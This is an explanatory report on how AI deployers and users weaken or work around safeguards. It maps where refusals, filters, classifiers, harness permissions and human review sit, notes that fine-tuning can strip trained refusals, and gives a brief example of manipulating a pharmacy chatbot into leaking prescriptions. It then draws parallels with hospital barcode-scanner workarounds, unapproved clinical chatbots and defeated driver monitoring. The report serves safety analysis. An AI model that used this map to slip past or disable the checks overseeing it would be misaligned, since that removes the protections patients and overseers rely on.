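# How deployers and users work around or weaken the safeguards in AI models

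## How an AI product is built and where its safeguards sit

An AI product usually has more than one maker. A developer trains the model, the part that reads and writes text, and either releases it or sells access to it. A deployer builds that model into something people can use, such as a shop's help desk or a programming tool, and the user works with the finished product. (OpenAI and Google call the deployer "the developer" in their documents.) All three can add safeguards against harm, such as refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters, instructions, approval steps, access limits and contract clauses. They can also weaken safeguards, often during ordinary work and without intending harm.

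### One question, there and back

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's app, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" A sound answer depends on which tablets the customer takes and how well their kidneys work.

The question starts on the pharmacy's screen, where the pharmacy can add a log-in, an age check and a notice that the adviser is software. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for deployers, recommends log-ins, a way to report bad answers and limits on the length of a question, and suggests menus instead of free text where a product allows them. This is only advice, and OpenAI can't see the pharmacy's screen. If the pharmacy dropped its age check, OpenAI might see no change in the traffic it receives.

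The pharmacy's server then adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the customer's question. The customer normally cannot see them. The pharmacy might use them to tell the model to keep answers under eighty words, to discuss only products on the shelves, and to send anyone with a question about prescription medicine to the pharmacist. The last instruction is a safeguard, and one employee can delete it in a few seconds.

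Next the server sends the whole bundle to the developer through an API, the interface that a deployer's software uses to send requests to a model. The request includes settings as well as text. Deployers who use Google's Gemini models can set filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and attempts to get past the filters. According to *Safety settings*, Google leaves all of these filters off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the model itself safe enough for most uses. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a code that stands for each end user, so that it can block one abuser without cutting off the whole company.

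The developer runs some checks that the pharmacy cannot switch off. For example, Google always blocks content that endangers children. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a classifier, a program that sorts requests by risk, for GPT-5 and later models. A company whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the company loses access. OpenAI currently blocks individual users over suspicious biology and chemistry. Nothing in that description suggests the classifier would catch a muddled answer about ibuprofen, which is a different kind of harm.

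The text now reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline some requests and to give some instructions priority over others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns ownership of this layer to the developer if the deployer, here the pharmacy, rents the model through an API, and to the deployer if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run them and change them. People usually change them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Fine-tuning can remove the same good behaviour that developers use it to instil. Some developers also offer fine-tuning on their own servers, and OpenAI runs safety checks on the resulting models.

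So far the model has only produced text, but it needs a tool to find out which tablets the customer takes. The model writes a request for the prescription record, and a separate piece of software, the harness, checks the request against the pharmacy's permissions, runs it and returns the result. A model that uses tools to carry out tasks is called an agent. The link to the prescription database is a connector, and many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the pharmacy sets up the harness, it decides whether the agent can read one record or all of them, whether it can change a record, and whether a person has to confirm first. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of agent systems, lists seven places to put a control: the incoming prompt, the model's plan, the tool interface, the running environment, the vetting of new tools, the audit log, and the organisation's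 rules for approving and revoking access. A deployer that runs the harness controls most of these.

The model receives the record and drafts a reply. Any output filters check the reply, and a pharmacist may review it too, before it appears on the customer's screen.

| Step | Safeguard that can sit there | Who controls it | Can it change without the developer knowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's screen | Log-in, age check, notice that the adviser is software | Deployer | Yes |
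| System prompt | Limits on topic, referral to a pharmacist | Deployer | The new text passes through the developer's servers, but nobody there has to approve it |
| API settings | Adjustable filters, user codes | Deployer, within the developer's limits | The developer receives them with each request |
| Developer's own checks | Classifiers, suspension of accounts | Developer | No |
| Model rented through an API | Trained refusals, ranking of instructions | Developer | No |
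| Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | The same | Deployer | Yes |
| Harness and connectors | Permissions, approval prompts, logs | Deployer, sometimes the user | Yes |
| Human review | A pharmacist reads the draft | Deployer and its staff | Yes |

### What developers leave to the deployer

OpenAI used to review products before they went live. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped requiring deployers to wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications in November 2022. Automated and manual monitoring replaced these checks. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. This rule does not cover applications that merely contain a model, like the pharmacy's, so deployers are mostly constrained by a contract rather than a review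 before launch.

The contracts differ on the ibuprofen question. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbids deployers to use the service to provide any medical advice. OpenAI forbids tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, a qualified person must review a recommendation to start, stop or adjust a medication before it reaches the patient, and the patient must be told that AI produced it. The rule does not cover general information.

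Explaining how ibuprofen works is therefore fine under Anthropic's terms, but telling this customer whether to take it with her tablets probably triggers the review. A small change to a product can make the review necessary. Once the connector supplies her prescriptions, the model can write a personal answer instead of only a general one, and a pharmacist has to read that answer before she does. But the request Anthropic receives may look the same whether or not a pharmacist will read the reply.

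The other set of rules covers what a system prompt may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are mostly prohibitions, such as those on helping with catastrophic harm, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by the deployer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest. They cover matters such as tone, and even a hint in the conversation can override them. Text that a tool returns has no authority by default.

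Many of a model's default behaviours rank below the deployer's instructions in that order. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) classes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own consumer products than about other companies' products. In ChatGPT, it promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and says that no customisation will override anything above the guideline level. It encourages companies that build on its API to do the same but, subject to its usage policies, does not require it. A customer who types the ibuprofen question into ChatGPT and then into a pharmacy app built on an OpenAI model therefore gets answers backed by different promises, with no obvious way to tell. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully live up to the Model Spec.

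Developers divide responsibility the same way. Google makes deployers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, and "solely responsible" for what their agents do. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* holds deployers responsible for making sure their users obey the law. Courts and regulators may assign responsibility differently.

### What each safeguard takes for granted

OpenAI concedes that a model accessed through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the deployer. The model also rarely has information about what will happen to its answer or what other safeguards surround it. The developer still has to decide during training how the model should behave, and so has to guess the typical use. Deployers, in turn, guess which problems the model will catch for them. Either guess can become wrong if people start using the product differently, even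 when no safeguard has changed.

Google's terms prohibit products that people under 18 are likely to use. If the pharmacy adds a page about acne and teenagers start visiting, it has probably broken that condition without changing the model or any filter. In December 2025, OpenAI published extra rules for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*), but it wrote them for ChatGPT. A model also needs some sign of a user's age before it can apply such rules.

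A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI says ChatGPT drops part of a very long conversation and that the user may not be aware of it. In a product built on the API, the deployer chooses which earlier messages to send to the model. A customer who mentioned kidney disease forty messages ago may get a reply from a model that no longer has that message, even though the model is still trained to be careful about kidney disease.

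Human review is at least as fragile. A pharmacist who gets twenty drafts in a shift can read them. If the chatbot becomes popular and there are four hundred, the software will still include the review step, but the pharmacist probably won't have time to review each draft "meaningfully", as Anthropic requires.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates safeguards by whether they survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can remove refusals trained into the weights, the model's parameters. Permissions in the harness survive unless whoever does the fine-tuning also controls the harness, and a provider's separate classifiers and account limits survive unless that person also controls the platform. A pharmacy that runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls the weights, the harness and the platform. Ansari considered a hostile fine-tuner, but the effect of fine-tuning on the weights does not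 depend on the motive.

Ansari also rated twenty ways of governing a model in use and found that fifteen already had a commercial basis in production. These are largely one person's judgements; a second rater rechecked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The rating assumed a "cooperative deployer", one that follows the documented procedures, reports honestly and applies the filters it says it applies. That assumption matters more here than the count, because a pharmacy that means to cooperate can still leave a filter off if nobody remembers to turn it on.

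*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites a long-standing point in safety engineering, Nancy Leveson's claim that statements about the safety of a piece of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) also draws on Leveson when it counts people and their foreseeable misuse as part of the system. Aircraft makers deal with this dependence on context by freezing the software once it is certified. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), this doesn't work for AI products because the developer may update the model that a deployer's product uses, and a change of prompt, tool or workflow can alter the model's behaviour enough to change the risk. Yet evaluators still mostly test isolated prompts and replies, without considering who the user is or what the interface looks like, according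 to *Safe for Whom?* (2025).

"Meaningless" seems too strong. A model that reliably refuses to help with nerve agents is worth having in almost any product, and *The Conscience Fallacy* itself grants that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk. We can learn a fair amount from testing the model alone when the harm is much the same whoever asks, but little when the danger depends on the person asking, as it does with ibuprofen.

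The standard remedy is to stack safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends considering this "defence-in-depth" for some harms, but warns that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. Stacking helps most when the layers fail independently, but in these products they often depend on one another. Google leaves its adjustable filters off because it trusts the model, and a deployer may skip building a filter because it trusts Google. If the deployer's system prompt then leads the model to behave in ways its training did not cover, there may be no other safeguard to catch it.

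### Attacks, customisation and workarounds

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that companies that modify someone else's model can raise its risks, on purpose or by accident, by making it more capable or by damaging its safety features. When users are included too, it helps to separate three kinds of conduct.

An attack is deliberate, as when someone poses as a customer and manipulates the chatbot into disclosing other people's prescriptions. Deployers are supposed to customise the product, but doing so can also weaken a safeguard. For example, the pharmacy's customers complain that every answer ends with "please speak to your pharmacist", so the pharmacy adds a line to the system prompt to leave the sentence out for common painkillers. A customer who takes blood pressure tablets then no longer sees the warning when asking about ibuprofen.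 A workaround is a departure from the intended way of using a system, made to get past an obstacle and reach a goal. A pharmacist with four hundred drafts to review uses a workaround by approving them all unread at closing time. So does a colleague who pastes a patient's question into a personal chatbot account because the official one keeps declining to answer. Much of the research on why people use workarounds comes from hospitals.

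This report is about customisation and workarounds, but more of the engineering has gone into defending against attacks. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a misbehaving user with few resources, the opponent they covered best. It is hard to say how many would be adequate for an overworked pharmacist, who is not an opponent.

The developers' contracts prohibit some of this conduct. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards", and Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing its guardrails without permission, which would apply even to an employee who meant well. Neither ban clearly covers the deleted warning, since the developer allowed the pharmacy to delete it. Google's terms for agents forbid deployers to "automatically bypass" a request for human confirmation. A script that presses "yes" on the pharmacist's behalf would break that rule, but the wording does not cover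 a pharmacist who presses "yes" four hundred times without reading the requests.

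## Hospital staff who work around barcode scanners and approved software

Hospitals have dealt with workarounds for longer than AI companies have, and much of the research on hospital workarounds concerns barcodes. In the early 2000s, some American hospitals began requiring nurses to scan a barcode on the patient and another on the drug before giving any medicine. Nurses soon found ways around the scanner, often because it was slow, broken or too far from the bed. Similar pressures now lead doctors and nurses to use chatbots that their hospitals have not approved.

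### What the scanner checks

Nurses use barcode medication administration to confirm what they call the five rights: the right patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth, for example) and time. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) sets out the intended steps. A nurse scans her own badge to open the system. She fetches the drugs, compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record, and scans the barcode on each packet and then the one on the patient's wristband. She gives the drugs only after these checks, then records that she has done so.

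The software compares the scans with the medication order and sounds or displays an alert if something doesn't match. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. She can also override when a barcode won't scan, since otherwise a smudged label could keep a patient from getting an urgent drug. A central database records every alert and override.

Hospitals scan barcodes when staff give a drug because there is rarely another check afterward. Koppel and colleagues cite estimates that 26% to 32% of medication errors in adult patients happen at this step, and that staff are far less likely to catch these than errors made earlier. The check also depends on the scanned barcode being the one on the patient's wrist, which the software can't confirm.

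### What nurses did instead

Koppel and colleagues studied barcode scanning between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest and a group of four East Coast hospitals with 929 beds in total. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, and sat in on hospital meetings about the scanners. At the Midwestern hospital, a team that included one of the researchers listed 202 ways giving a drug could go wrong, 92 of them related to the scanning system. The researchers also reviewed one month of override records from the East Coast hospitals.

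The researchers found fifteen kinds of workaround. In seven of these, someone leaves out a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient. A second nurse who is supposed to check a high-risk drug may confirm it without looking. In an eighth kind, the nurse records a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. The remaining seven change how someone performs a step, or add a new one. A nurse who needs four tablets may scan one packet four times and miss that another packet holds a different dose. Nurses mute the alarms to let patients sleep. They also stick copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards and supply cupboards, or wear them on their sleeves.

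Koppel and colleagues considered none of this malicious. They traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, which they sorted into five groups.

| Where the cause lies | Number of causes | Example | Kinds of workaround linked to it, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner beeps for most functions, so a warning can sound like a confirmation | 15 |
| Hospital organisation | 12 | A label reminding staff to scan the barcode covers the barcode | 15 |
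| The task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than giving the drug without it | 14 |
| The patient | 2 | The patient is asleep, in the shower or too agitated | 7 |
| Surroundings | 3 | The insulin is in a refrigerator away from the scanner | 7 |

Some causes made others worse. After a few batteries failed, staff kept the computer carts charging all the time, which made the batteries fail sooner. Carts plugged into a corridor wall couldn't go to the bedside, so nurses scanned the drugs in the corridor and took the scanner into the room, where they could no longer see a warning on the cart's screen.

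The nurses knew someone was watching them, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. The hospitals were also well regarded and had money to spend on technology. Koppel and colleagues expected other hospitals to have additional workarounds.

### How often nurses overrode the system

In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the system for 31,772 of 307,698 drug administrations, or 10.3%. They overrode the patient check 6,035 times out of 142,203, or 4.2%. The paper misstates the number of overridden patient alerts before exclusions as 3,785. Subtracting the trouble-free cases from the total gives 6,875. The error doesn't affect the 4.2% figure.

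The 10.3% is a share of all the drugs nurses gave, not of the warnings they saw, and an override includes any drug given without a successful scan. For 24,620 of the drug overrides, more than three quarters, the recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan. Another 5,062 involved a damaged or missing barcode. In most of these cases the nurse probably had no warning about a wrong drug to ignore.

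When the scanner did detect a mismatch, nurses often acted on it. In the year from June 2006, the same hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts after which the nurse apparently switched to a different drug or patient. That is nearly four per thousand scans. Some of those alerts may well have prevented serious harm.

Other alerts went off when staff were doing their work correctly. Hospitals stocked morphine in 10 mg syringes, although doctors usually ordered much less. To give 4 mg, a nurse had to scan the 10 mg barcode and then override an overdose alarm. A nurse who does this several times a shift has less reason to stop and think when the same alarm is correct. (Programmers can form a similar habit with an AI agent's approval prompts.) Pharmacists also used workarounds in a study of alerts for high-risk drugs summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

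The override records also miss some of the most worrying behaviour. If a nurse scans a copy of a wristband on a doorjamb, the software records a normal scan.

### From a soaked wristband to the wrong patient

Suppose a patient has soaked his wristband and the scanner can't read it. His nurse can override the patient check and type a reason every time he needs a drug, or she can get him a new wristband. She is busy, so she instead prints a spare copy of his barcode, which scans on the first try, and clips it to a ring on her belt.

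The copy also means she no longer has to wake him or reach under a blanket for his arm. Before long she has copies for all her patients, including those whose wristbands work.

One evening she scans the copy of Mr Adams's barcode and his tablets in the corridor. A colleague asks her for help, and afterwards she takes the tablets into Mr Baker's room. No alarm sounds, because the software has already matched the tablets to Mr Adams's barcode. Mr Adams may also miss his dose, because his record now shows that he received it.

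Most of the time she will recognise her patients and nothing will go wrong. But if she mistakes one patient for another, the scanner, which is meant to catch that error, can't help her. If she had overridden the check and typed "wristband wet", the hospital would at least have known that nobody had scanned the patient. Using the copies instead lowers the number of overrides on her ward, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

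Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who had a drug with a smudged label. She copied the label from the hospital's ordering system and scanned the copy instead. The scanner was then comparing the order with itself, so it would have reported a match whatever was in the packet.

### Alter's theory of workarounds

In *Theory of Workarounds* (2014), Steven Alter, an information systems researcher at the University of San Francisco, drew on about 300 articles to look for what such cases have in common with workarounds in call centres, factories and social work. He defines a workaround as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, which someone makes to get past something that seems to block a goal. The obstacle may be a broken machine, an established practice or a manager's expectation. The goal may be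 the organisation's or only the person's own.

Under Alter's definition, a workaround requires an existing process or set of practices, a goal, something that a person might see as an obstacle, and the ability to think of a way past it and carry it out. A nurse who picks up the wrong packet by accident isn't using a workaround, because she isn't trying to get past anything. Alter also excludes attacks by people outside the organisation and formal projects to redesign the work.

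In his account, the decision starts when someone notices that the situation doesn't allow what the job requires. The nurse has drugs due at nine o'clock and a scanner that won't read a wristband. She thinks of ways around the problem and weighs their benefits, drawbacks and risks. One risk is getting caught, so her decision depends partly on how closely the hospital monitors her. It also depends on what she knows, what she thinks is right and what the hospital rewards. She then chooses an option and carries it out, or chooses none. The consequences may be limited to her ward or affect people elsewhere who rely on her records.

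Alter adds that workarounds can last. An improvisation takes seconds or minutes, but if it works, colleagues may copy it and make it routine within weeks. Over months or years, it may lead to an official change in the system. Temporary fixes also tend to become permanent without anyone deciding to keep them.

The most obvious benefit of workarounds is that work can continue. Alter cites engineers who knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they entered the pipes as cold and got better results. These engineers understood the program's flaw, and Alter thinks such knowledge matters a great deal. People are more likely to create new problems when they don't know why a procedure exists.

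In his nursing-home example, by contrast, the ordering software blocked excessive doses, and staff got past the block by entering several smaller doses of the same drug. They could have asked the doctor or pharmacist whether the large dose was a mistake. In another case, at an AT&T switching station that handled telecommunications for New York's airports, warnings about battery power had been disabled because of false alarms. When the station later had a power problem, the missing warnings were one of several causes of a failure that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

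Workarounds can also damage information that someone else needs. Call-centre staff who type dummy data to get to the next screen may serve the customer faster, but a colleague may later rely on that data.

The theory is a good list of things to look for. It is harder to say how well it predicts what people will do, because Alter developed it by adjusting it until it accommodated the examples he had found. He acknowledges that many of the original accounts lacked the detail needed to confirm his sequence of steps. He also found no accounts of people who considered a workaround and decided against it. Those are exactly the cases one would want in order to find out whether monitoring or ethical doubts make a difference. (Alter later proposed a method for predicting workarounds.)

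### What should count as a workaround

Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers and found five groups of definitions of "workaround". Several papers borrowed Alter's definition, but none used his theory to study an actual workaround.

Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk think Alter's definition of a workaround is too broad. Alter includes doctors who adjust a diagnosis code to get paid more, and hospitals that add staff in the week of an inspection. Another paper in their review describes hospital employees who looked up the medical records of an Arizona congresswoman after she was shot. The employees had no medical reason to look, and several lost their jobs. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk argue that this wasn't a workaround, because the hospital had never provided an approved way for staff to satisfy their curiosity about a patient. Under their definition, a workaround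 occurs when something blocks the designed path to a goal and a person takes another path to the same goal while the block stays at least partly in place.

The narrower definition is more practical because it separates problems a hospital can fix with better equipment, such as the nurse's soaked wristband, from the employees' snooping, which better equipment wouldn't stop.

"The same goal" is ambiguous, though. The nurse and the hospital both want Mr Adams to get his tablets. But the hospital added the wristband scan to confirm who he is, and her copied barcode doesn't do that. She has achieved the goal of the procedure but not of the step she worked around. This is common with safeguards because they exist to prevent something that usually doesn't happen, so a person can skip one and still appear to have done the job.

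### Do workarounds do more good than harm?

Some workarounds are sensible, because a patient who needs a drug immediately shouldn't have to wait while a nurse looks for a working scanner. Koppel and colleagues accept that a workaround can be good, neutral or dangerous for the patient. They doubt that more rules would help, since many of the causes lay in the equipment and in how the hospitals had organised the work. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk suggest that workarounds may have prevented more medical errors than they caused. This seems to me mostly a guess, since they offer no count to support it.

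Hospitals can also learn from workarounds what is wrong with their systems. One group at the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied replaced the batteries in all its machines. The manufacturers changed some of their hardware and software in response to the findings, and several workarounds became less common.

One reason not to work around barcode scanners is that they can prevent many medication errors when used properly. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies that found scanning can reduce medication errors by 65% to 86%. It also describes errors that Pennsylvania hospitals reported despite having scanners. In some of them, staff had used a workaround or overridden an alert. These reports show that such errors happen, but not how often, because nobody files a report when a workaround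 causes no problems.

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could make possible, but they didn't measure harm either. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a Dutch study, notes that earlier research on scanning had concentrated on describing workarounds. Describing them is also difficult. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, found examples in 46 studies, but the reviewers could only tell whether some of these were workarounds by looking at the nurse's reasons.

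Later work gives some reason to doubt that hospitals learn much from workarounds. Patient Safety Solutions cites a 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues that found scanning problems were still widespread. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, found that scanning made work more accurate and consistent, but that interruptions and a poor fit with the way staff work could easily undo the benefit. The review also listed drugs and wristbands without usable barcodes as barriers. Koppel and colleagues had reported the same fault in 2008, and wrote then that hospital committees routinely discussed workarounds and that manufacturers knew of many.

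I would judge a workaround mainly by whether the hospital can see what happened. An honest override leaves a record, and with a few thousand of these records the hospital can tell which wards have bad wristbands. Scanning a copied barcode gives the hospital false information, so it is worse than an override even if the nurse gives the same drug at the same time either way.

### Chatbots that the hospital has not approved

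A doctor who puts a patient's test results into a chatbot on her own phone may leave no record at the hospital. Researchers and the trade press call this "shadow AI", AI that staff use at work without their organisation's approval.

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from 357 Swedish doctors about how AI had changed their work. The researchers hadn't set out to study unapproved tools, and were surprised when many doctors described using tools that nobody had certified or bought for the purpose. The doctors mostly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts on their own devices.

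Some doctors used ChatGPT for a second opinion. One removed the identifying details from a patient's history, examination and test results, then asked what the diagnosis might be. Others asked about rare diseases or symptoms that were hard to interpret. One used it to turn complicated radiology reports into letters patients could understand. Doctors also wanted to keep up with research, and some were curious and had programmed their own tools.

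The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, which is a long time ago for chatbots. The survey also included only doctors who already used AI at work, so it doesn't measure how common the practice was. More recent surveys can help with that, although each has limitations.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 American health workers in December 2025, half administrators and half care providers. BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) reports that 17% admitted to using an unauthorised tool, and a further 40% had come across one without using it. One in ten said they had used such a tool for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells software for clinical decisions, so it has an interest in making its free competitors look risky. But people may be reluctant to admit to breaking a rule, so the true figure could be higher than 17%.

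According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, Black Book Market Research found that a much larger share, 58% of 136 front-line staff, had used a general tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for work in the past month. But Black Book counted "informal" use as well as unapproved use. In *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, 65.3% of 1,136 American nurses had used generative AI for a work task in the past year. That figure covers any generative AI tool, so it doesn't measure how many nurses were breaking a rule. The nurses also came from an online panel that may have attracted people who like technology.

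The reasons people give are more consistent. Half of the people in the Wolters Kluwer survey cited a need for faster work. Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, surveyed 278 mental health professionals, many of whom worked outside hospitals. They found that 77.7% said AI saved time and made them more productive, while 62.9% worried about privacy and security. Many evidently used the tools despite this worry. One of the 12 clinicians they interviewed said her workplace had banned ChatGPT and given staff Copilot, which she considered "very inferior". Another said the rules at work were unclear and many people were using AI privately.

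### Which protections go missing

In the earlier radiology example, a doctor copies a scan report into her personal chatbot account, asks for a plain-language version and pastes the result into a letter to the patient.

The hospital's privacy arrangements don't cover a chatbot that a doctor uses through her own account. If the hospital had bought the chatbot, it could have negotiated over where the report goes, how long the company keeps it and who can read it. The doctor has accepted whatever terms came with her account. She can delete the patient's name first, as the Swedish doctor did, but then the patient's privacy depends on her remembering every time, and an unusual illness may still identify the patient.

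The hospital also has no record of the exchange. Suppose the report says "no sign of a tumour" and the letter leaves out the "no". If the patient calls and the hospital investigates, it will find the report and the letter, but nothing to show that a chatbot was used. It can't check whether other letters contain the same kind of error. By comparison, when a nurse overrides a barcode scanner, the stated reason is saved in a central database.

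EU law also requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass a formal assessment before anyone uses it on patients. Petersson and colleagues note that general chatbots such as ChatGPT haven't passed one. They consider diagnosis by chatbot the clearest problem under this law and most administrative use a grey area. Whether or not the law allows her letter, nobody at the hospital has tested how well the chatbot rewrites radiology reports. Only the doctor, who was using the chatbot to save time, checks what it writes.

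The developer's trained refusals and account checks remain in place, but they won't catch a missing "no" or a muddled answer about ibuprofen.

Official approval restores only some of the safeguards that unapproved tools lack. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial of a general-purpose model with hospital doctors at the Mayo Clinic. Of the 20 who answered the first survey, 18 used the model, as did 15 of the 17 who answered the last. They still named invented information, unclear sources and privacy as the main risks. Written policies also leave gaps. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that, among clinicians who knew about their organisation's AI policies, 51% were aware of a list of approved and unapproved tools, but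 only 35% knew of any guidance on checking whether the output was accurate.

### How well Alter's account fits

Much of this seems to fit Alter's theory. The Australian clinician with the inferior Copilot had an official tool, a job to do, an obstacle and an easy alternative. The incentives also fit. Petersson and colleagues argue that doctors benefit from a chatbot immediately, while many of the risks come later and fall on the hospital. Monitoring is weak, and some managers may prefer it that way. Chinese nurses interviewed for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* described their hospitals as "turning a blind eye". Alter had already found supervisors who quietly tolerated workarounds of official systems.

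Curiosity is harder to explain as a response to an obstacle. Some of the Swedish doctors tried chatbots because they found them interesting, and the care providers in the Wolters Kluwer survey chose curiosity as a reason slightly more often than better functionality. Nothing was blocking these people. Calling the hospital's rules an obstacle to a personal goal of learning about AI would stretch the term to include any rule that somebody would rather not follow.

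It also isn't always clear that there is a rule. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed the staff who look after inpatients at one large American hospital. Of the 70 they asked, 54 replied, and 36 of those used AI in their clinical work. The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any of the tools. Of the 36 users, 28 chose OpenEvidence, a service for medical professionals that draws on medical journals, and only four mainly used ChatGPT.

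This probably isn't a workaround by Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's definition, since the doctors could still look things up in the usual places. Alter's definition might include it if those places were too slow. I think the narrower definition fits better here, because the doctors seem to have chosen a reference tool much as they might choose a textbook. The choice could still be unsafe, and a hospital that worries only about staff who break its rules would miss the problem. Bagla and colleagues found little published research on how well OpenEvidence performs, and they warn that clinicians may trust a product too much because its makers market it as medical.

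The biggest difficulty arises when people weigh the risks. A nurse who scans a barcode on her belt can see that it isn't on the patient. She may underestimate the danger, but she has most of the relevant facts. A doctor using a chatbot has fewer. Several of the clinicians whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed didn't know what happened to information after they entered it. Bagla and colleagues add that a company can change the model behind its tool without telling users, so a doctor who tested the tool carefully may be relying on a different model a few months later.

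Koppel and colleagues wanted hospitals to make following the procedure easier than working around it. For barcode scanners, that meant better batteries, readable wristbands and the right size of syringe. The obvious equivalent for AI is an approved chatbot. Petersson and colleagues also recommend supervised places to experiment, because they expect that a ban on its own would lead staff to hide their use of unapproved tools even more. These measures would probably help a doctor who only wants to write letters faster, but are less likely to help one who already has an approved tool and thinks the chatbot on her phone is better.

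## Drivers who defeat attention monitoring

Some cars can steer themselves but still need a driver to supervise. The car's software checks for a sign of attention, such as a hand on the wheel, but a driver can supply that sign while looking at a phone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, spent more than two and a half years investigating this problem in Tesla's Autopilot.

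### Why the car needs an attentive driver

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the two features that make up Tesla's Autopilot. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes Autopilot as Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when something goes wrong.

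Often the driver also has to notice that something is going wrong. If Autopilot fails to detect a fire engine parked across the lane, it won't brake or warn the driver. The driver can still stop if they are looking at the road, but otherwise they will probably hit the fire engine at full speed.

It is hard to keep paying attention to a car that steers itself. In an ordinary car, a driver who stops paying attention finds out within seconds because the car drifts. But someone supervising a car that has steered itself correctly for a hundred miles can look away without consequence, and may do so for longer the next time. Carmakers therefore monitor the driver as well as the road.

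The older method uses a sensor to measure torque, the small twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no hand for a while, the car displays a warning, then adds sounds, and may then switch off the driver-assistance system. But the sensor gives the same reading whether a driver holding the wheel is watching the road or reading a message.

Many newer cars have a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. This comes closer to measuring attention, but the carmaker still has to decide how much looking away to allow. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that Ford's system let a brief glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert. A driver could look elsewhere for most of a journey without triggering the alert. Before a crash in San Antonio, a Ford driver repeatedly looked away from the road, with only minimal glances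 back.

### The product that silenced the warning

Some drivers found the hands-on-wheel warnings annoying, and companies began selling products that stopped the warnings even when the driver wasn't paying attention. One was the Autopilot Buddy, marketed as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device". In 2018 NHTSA sent the seller a cease and desist letter. According to NHTSA's *Consumer Advisory*, the letter gave the company until 29 June to respond and to certify that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the product in the US. The seller had stated on its website that the product was for track use only.

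NHTSA could act because it regulates car accessories as "motor vehicle equipment". Its deputy administrator, Heidi King, said the product "disables an important safeguard" and could endanger other road users as well as the customer.

Using such a product is a workaround in Alter's sense, but letting one's eyes wander while keeping a hand on the wheel is not. Banning these products only helps with drivers who use them, though both behaviors may have the same result on the road.

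### What NHTSA found in the crashes

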